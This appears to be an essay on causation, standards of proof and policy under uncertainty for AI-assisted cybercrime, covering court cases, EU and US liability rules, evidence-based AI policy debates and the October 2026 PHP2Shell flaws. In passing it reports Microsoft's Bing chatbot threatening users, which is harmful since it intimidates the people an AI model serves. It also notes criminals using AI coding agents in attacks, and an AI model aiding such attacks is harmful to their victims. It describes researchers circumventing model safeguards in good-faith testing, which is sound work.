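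Brown mistakenly treats the scientific standard as a probability of 0.95. A result is statistically significant at the usual level if chance alone would produce data at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, which does not make the hypothesis 95% probable. Brown's argument still holds, because a causal claim can be more likely than not even when the available study is too small to reach significance.

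Brown describes the judge's reasoning as inference to the best explanation, with the condition that the explanation must also be probable. He disagrees with some theorists of evidence, notably Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who would accept the better of two poor explanations. In the invented country, AI was the best single explanation of the rise when its probability was 0.43, but it would not meet Brown's condition until the news from the neighbouring country raised that probability to 0.55.

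Timing can help a judge choose between causes. In the English case *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went blind after doctors negligently gave it too much oxygen, but up to five other conditions could have caused the blindness. The House of Lords declined to infer that the oxygen caused it. Brown suggests that the patient in *Snell* had probably lived with her other illnesses for years without losing her sight, while the baby had no such history. That would make the operation a better explanation of her blindness, though the judges did not give this as their reason.

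National statistics are a poor basis for an individual claim. In the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's example, 501 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo did not pay. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 0.501, but it would be absurd to let the organiser collect from all 1,000.

AI companies would benefit from similar arithmetic. When AI raised the number of attacks in the invented country from 2,000 to 2,400, only 400 of them, or 17%, would not have happened without it. A victim who sued with no other evidence would lose. AI would have to more than double the number of attacks before the totals alone could show that it probably caused any particular one. By contrast, smokers died of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers, so smoking caused about eight in nine of their lung cancer deaths.

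### Presumptions against AI products

Victims of AI systems face a further difficulty, since the company usually has the evidence and the system may be hard for anyone to explain. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court must presume some of these in certain conditions:

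- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

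The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the last one, the claimant must still give evidence of likelihood. This presumption mainly helps people who have good evidence but cannot explain how the system works internally.

Before the Directive was final, Grozdanovski argued in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that its rules on evidence mainly help people find out whether a company complied with safety standards. To establish why a system produced a harmful result, they also need an explanation of how it reached that result, because a company can follow every standard and still have a system that fails in one case.

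*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) proposes that American courts presume a malfunction when an advanced AI system is opaque and someone uses it to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining the decision. The paper applies the idea to hiring systems that may discriminate. The presumption puts the duty to explain on whoever is best able to do so, but it doesn't establish that the malfunction caused the harm, because a rejected applicant might have lost to a stronger candidate anyway.

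Neither approach would help ransomware victims much. An agent that follows a criminal's instructions has not obviously malfunctioned, and it does not make the kind of decision about the victim that Hiller and Sewell have in mind. Also, only people, not organisations, can claim under the Directive, so a hospital could not sue. An injured patient might have a case if attackers got in through a flaw in the hospital's own AI system, since the company behind a defective product remains liable even if a third party contributed to the damage.

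### What each standard would allow against ransomware

Suppose the invented country's regulators and courts had powers over AI with the same standards as these laws. The evidence consists of the analyst's figures, including the 0.55 probability that AI is the main cause, and a few attacks on hospitals that investigators traced to AI agents.

| Action | Nearest standard | Would the evidence be enough? |
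|---|---|---|
| Demand AI companies' logs | FTC investigations | Yes |
| Require a report on each traced attack | EU reporting duties | Yes, if it caused a serious incident |
| Warn the public about AI agents | Drug labels | Yes |
| Phase in identity checks | Leaded petrol | Probably |
| Suspend the agents | Benzene | Probably not |
| Award damages to one victim | *Snell v. Farrell* | Only with evidence about that attack |
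| Ban articles that explain hacking methods | Video games | No |

Identity checks would probably pass because the regulator would need only a rational case that AI agents add significantly to the danger, without having to show that AI was the main cause. The traced attacks and the rise next door would support that case. Like the lead limits, the checks would also leave the product on sale.

A suspension would meet the first part of the *Benzene* test if the agents probably add a significant number of attacks, even if they are not the main cause. It would probably fail the requirement that the measure substantially reduce the risk, as the limits for cottonseed mills failed it. If most criminals switched to an open model, the risk would hardly fall. Better evidence that AI was to blame would not solve this problem, but evidence about what gangs did after earlier account bans might.

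A hospital that sued an AI company over a gang's cyberattack would need logs of the attack. If the logs showed that the gang got in only after the company's AI agent found a flaw, a judge could infer that the attack would have failed without the agent. The hospital would also have to show that the company was at fault, for example because it had ignored warnings about the customer behind the attack.

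Meeting a legal standard does not make a measure wise. The petrol standard might allow identity checks when the probability that AI is driving the harm is 0.43, even if wrongly blaming AI were harmful enough that the checks would do more harm than good on average. A wise measure can also fail a legal standard. OSHA could not lawfully lower the benzene limit on the evidence it presented in 1978, but it adopted the same limit nine years later.

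## Measures that can be taken while the cause is uncertain

Policymakers rarely have the evidence they would like when a harm starts to grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may leave the harm unchecked.

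A government considering only one measure must either act before the cause is confirmed or wait while the harm may continue. If it has several options, it can start with those that make sense whether or not AI is the cause, and gather more evidence in the meantime. People disagree about how much evidence even light measures need.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for the most powerful AI models and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should make new rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a milder position that year, calling for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies.

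*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard makes governments neglect some risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily spot openly prejudiced statements from a language model, but a model that avoids them may still describe some groups less favourably. Companies also employ or fund many AI researchers. Five of the 17 in Bommasani's group had industry positions that their article did not list.

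Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

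The tobacco comparison is mainly about delay after strong evidence was available. By 1965 the US government had published its review linking smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI and cybercrime. Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists were predicting damage before anyone could detect it. But they based their predictions on physics, and forecasts of what criminals will do with the next AI model have no such basis. An industry that benefits from delay may still have sound arguments for it, but its interest is a good reason to check them.

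Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They do not want governments to ban products on weak evidence, but they see poor understanding of a risk as a reason to introduce process rules that would improve that understanding.

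"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (Casper and colleagues, February 2025) proposes 15 regulatory goals for gathering evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up institutes to study the risks and test models. Developers would register their most powerful models, assess the risks and let outsiders do the same, monitor how people use the models after release, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Of the seven jurisdictions the paper compared, only the European Union required reports on monitoring after release. Without such duties, companies have a reason to keep poor records, because lawyers often advise them not to write down dangers that an opponent could later show to a jury.

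In 2025 Bommasani's group, with three new members, argued that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal action. Casper and colleagues want much the same evidence, and both groups accept that stricter measures need more of it. But Casper's group favors compulsion more and suspects that calls for evidence are often an excuse.

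Critics object that disclosure duties cost money and fall on companies whose models may have harmed nobody. By Casado's test, even a reporting duty is premature until someone shows that AI adds to the harm. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork is a far lighter burden than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take the most demanding steps. That is a good answer for those three companies, but not for a small developer without a compliance department. Needless reports also burden the regulators who must read them, as the FDA found when its low reporting standard for drug trials produced many uninformative reports.

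A worse problem with Casado's test is that the companies hold many of the records needed to estimate AI's marginal risk, so a government that waited for the estimate before asking for the records might wait indefinitely. It would be fairer to limit disclosure duties to records that could change a decision. If a ministry would introduce identity checks whatever the logs showed, it would not need the logs for that decision.

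### Measures that help whatever the cause

Installing software fixes, keeping offline copies of data and delaying suspicious payments can reduce harm whoever or whatever is behind it. To act, a government needs to know only that the harm is large enough to justify the measure and that the measure works. The UK cyber agency found that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, which is evidence that such security measures work.

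Suppose a bank waits a day before sending large payments to anyone the customer hasn't paid before. Each month it delays 10,000 payments, of which 100 are frauds averaging £3,000, and 30 of the victims realise in time to cancel. The delay saves £90,000. If it costs each of the 9,900 other customers £5 in inconvenience, the total cost is £49,500. If the same share of victims cancel, the savings exceed the cost as long as at least 56 of the 10,000 payments are frauds, whether criminals wrote the messages that deceived the victims themselves or used a chatbot.

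The bank can test the delay by first introducing it for a random half of its customers. It should extend the delay to smaller payments if that half loses less money overall than the other half. It should drop the delay if fraudsters coach their victims through the wait or persuade them to pay in cryptocurrency instead.

Measures like these can also weaken the case for restricting AI. In the invented country, identity checks cost 3 units and could avert 10, so they were worthwhile if the probability that AI was the cause exceeded 0.3. If better security prevented enough attacks that the checks could avert only 6 units, the threshold would rise to 0.5. The analyst's estimate of 0.43 would then no longer justify the checks, although the evidence about AI had not changed.

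### Measures that gather evidence

A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a duty to collect evidence, but the duty also requires a good form and someone to read the answers. The FBI's "AI related" label depends on what victims happen to mention. A better form would ask every victim whether the attacker used AI and how the victim knows. An answer based on server logs should count for more than a guess based on a fluent email. The form should also ask when the attack took place, so that a rise in reports caused by the new duty is not mistaken for a rise in attacks. A sample of organisations should report failed attacks too, because investigators need to know whether attackers who use AI succeed more often.

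AI companies' logs are useful only if companies keep them for longer than victims take to discover an attack. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and a hospital finds the intruder after 60, nobody can match the intrusion to the logs. Keeping all logs for a year would solve that problem but would also store the private conversations of millions of lawful users, which a thief might steal. Keeping only the logs of suspicious accounts is a compromise, but it loses the logs of attackers the company failed to notice.

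Outside researchers need permission as well as data. To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, they often have to get around its safeguards, and many developers' terms of service forbid this. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates asked companies to promise not to punish people who do this in good faith.

A rise in reports that mention AI should not lead to tighter rules by itself, because adding a question about AI to a form will raise the count from zero. Regulators would have a better reason to tighten the rules if traced incidents showed that AI carried out steps at which the same attackers had previously failed. They should narrow the duty if a category of record goes unused for several years, or if most reports are too vague to help. They should also drop any restrictions meant to keep AI from attackers if the records show that attackers do equally well without it.

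### Measures aimed at particular users

An AI company can ban an account on evidence about that account alone. But attackers are rare among its users, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of a company's million users are attackers, and its detector flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so about 92% of automatic bans would be mistakes. The company could instead respond to a flag with a human review or an identity check, and ban only accounts whose records show an attack.

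The effect of bans and checks also depends on how attackers respond. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes an October 2026 hacking campaign. The security company Dream found evidence that the hackers had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had used the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. Hackers with several AI tools might lose little if one company banned them.

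AI companies should track the criminal gangs they ban and compare their later attacks with those of similar gangs that kept their accounts. If the banned gangs attack less often, more companies should adopt the bans and share what they know about who was behind the accounts. If they continue at the same rate, the bans are not reducing harm, although a company may still refuse to serve criminals. The comparison is imperfect, because the gangs that get caught may be the careless ones, whose attacks would have declined anyway. Governments that require identity checks should also count the security teams and other lawful users who give up on the product because of them. If these users greatly outnumber the attackers the checks stop, governments should drop the requirement.

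### Measures with an end date

A government may want a heavier measure, such as a suspension, when serious harm could happen before the evidence arrives. A suspension makes sense if the government can undo it and expects to learn something useful before it ends. A ministry that counts ransomware attacks once a year would learn very little from a 30-day suspension.

If a measure has an end date, the government must explain why it wants to continue, instead of opponents having to persuade it to stop. When American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968, they set no end date, so its supporters had to produce evidence that it was safe.

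Bommasani's group recommended protocols that set out in advance how to respond to possible findings, as governments already do in disaster policy. In the invented country, ministers could suspend anonymous access to AI agents for six months while a neighbour left access open. They might agree beforehand to renew the suspension, or extend it to other products, if attacks fell by at least a tenth relative to the neighbour, and to end it early if hospitals reported more successful attacks because their defenders had lost access to the agents.

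The ministers should also decide what happens if the results are unclear, since that is the most likely outcome. For ransomware, the suspension could lapse, because the government can impose it again. If a model's release can't be reversed, renewing the restriction might be safer. Attackers will also know when the suspension ends, so if the number of attacks falls during it and jumps afterwards, some gangs may only have postponed their attacks.

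### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that could give an attacker control of a server. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the company Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks.

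The largest web hosts received the fixes early, under an agreement to keep the flaws secret. Most other organisations had to install the fixes after the announcement. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were installed.

There were good reasons to worry about the PHP flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attempts to exploit them began on 17 October. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, wrote on the day of the announcement that experts knew of working attacks. OpenAI, which had helped with the research, called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

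Some organisations restricted services or took them offline before seeing what attackers would do. *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords the government had taken the sites down to protect data. The BBC also restricted its services. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) reports that the Dutch authorities closed several government portals and DigiD, the login for public services. Banks and airlines in Japan took services offline.

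Reports of the damage are incomplete. *So hart trifft das Riesen-Datenleck Schweizer Betriebe* (Benn, 2026) describes thousands of Swiss websites going down and quotes a security expert's warning, on the second day, that the damage to firms could quickly reach millions. Many interruptions were short. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports that emergency work at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, ended at 00:30 UTC on 22 October. That morning, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Sicherheitslücke im Internet* reported that many other sites were back. But a few hours without DigiD may have mattered more to somebody with a deadline than a day without Wikipedia.

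Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

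SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 had blamed the flaws for a break-in at a European government agency, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm it. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, adds that the American agency CISA had confirmed real exploitation but that the feared mass attacks had not happened. By 29 October, Greig reports, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Dream's investigators had found 24 compromised firewalls (devices that filter a network's traffic).

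Irei (2026) asked in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins does not settle the question, because organisations had to decide on 21 October with what they knew then. Suppose that closing a website for 12 hours cost £10,000 and a break-in would have cost £1 million. By the threshold formula, closing was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during those hours was above 1%. One researcher had built a working attack in less than a day, so 1% was a reasonable guess for a prominent site. If 100 such sites had stayed open, each with an independent 1% risk, there would still have been a 37% chance of no break-ins.

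The outcome suggests that the risk to each site was below 1%. Many thousands of sites stayed online without the fixes, and a 1% risk to each would probably have led to far more known break-ins. Whittaker concludes that the world "got lucky". An organisation facing a similar flaw should take into account that these flaws were harder to exploit than people had feared, but nobody could have known that on the first day.

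The caution may also explain some of the luck. Attackers could not break into a site that was offline, and each fix removed a target. Whittaker thinks the secrecy agreement probably prevented break-ins as well. The shutdowns may have added little, because many countries took less drastic steps than the Netherlands and did not suffer mass attacks either. There could still be more cases than are known. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the hackers only planted software that would let them return later, and victims of such attacks may not notice for months.

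The better argument that some organisations overreacted is that they had less disruptive ways to protect themselves. Cloudflare began filtering out attack traffic at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, so some of its customers could perhaps have stayed online while they installed the fix. Sites whose hosts had fixed the flaws in advance did not need to close. A site with no personal data also had less to lose than a government login service, unless attackers could use it to reach other systems.

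None of these decisions depended on whether attackers were using AI, because a shutdown protects a site against human and automated attacks alike. Fear of AI affected only how quickly people expected the attacks to come. Dream's evidence supports the claim that AI was involved in one campaign, but not that the campaign would have failed or taken longer without AI. To find out which precautions were worth taking, cyber agencies could ask organisations when they went offline, when they installed the fix and which attacks reached them in between.
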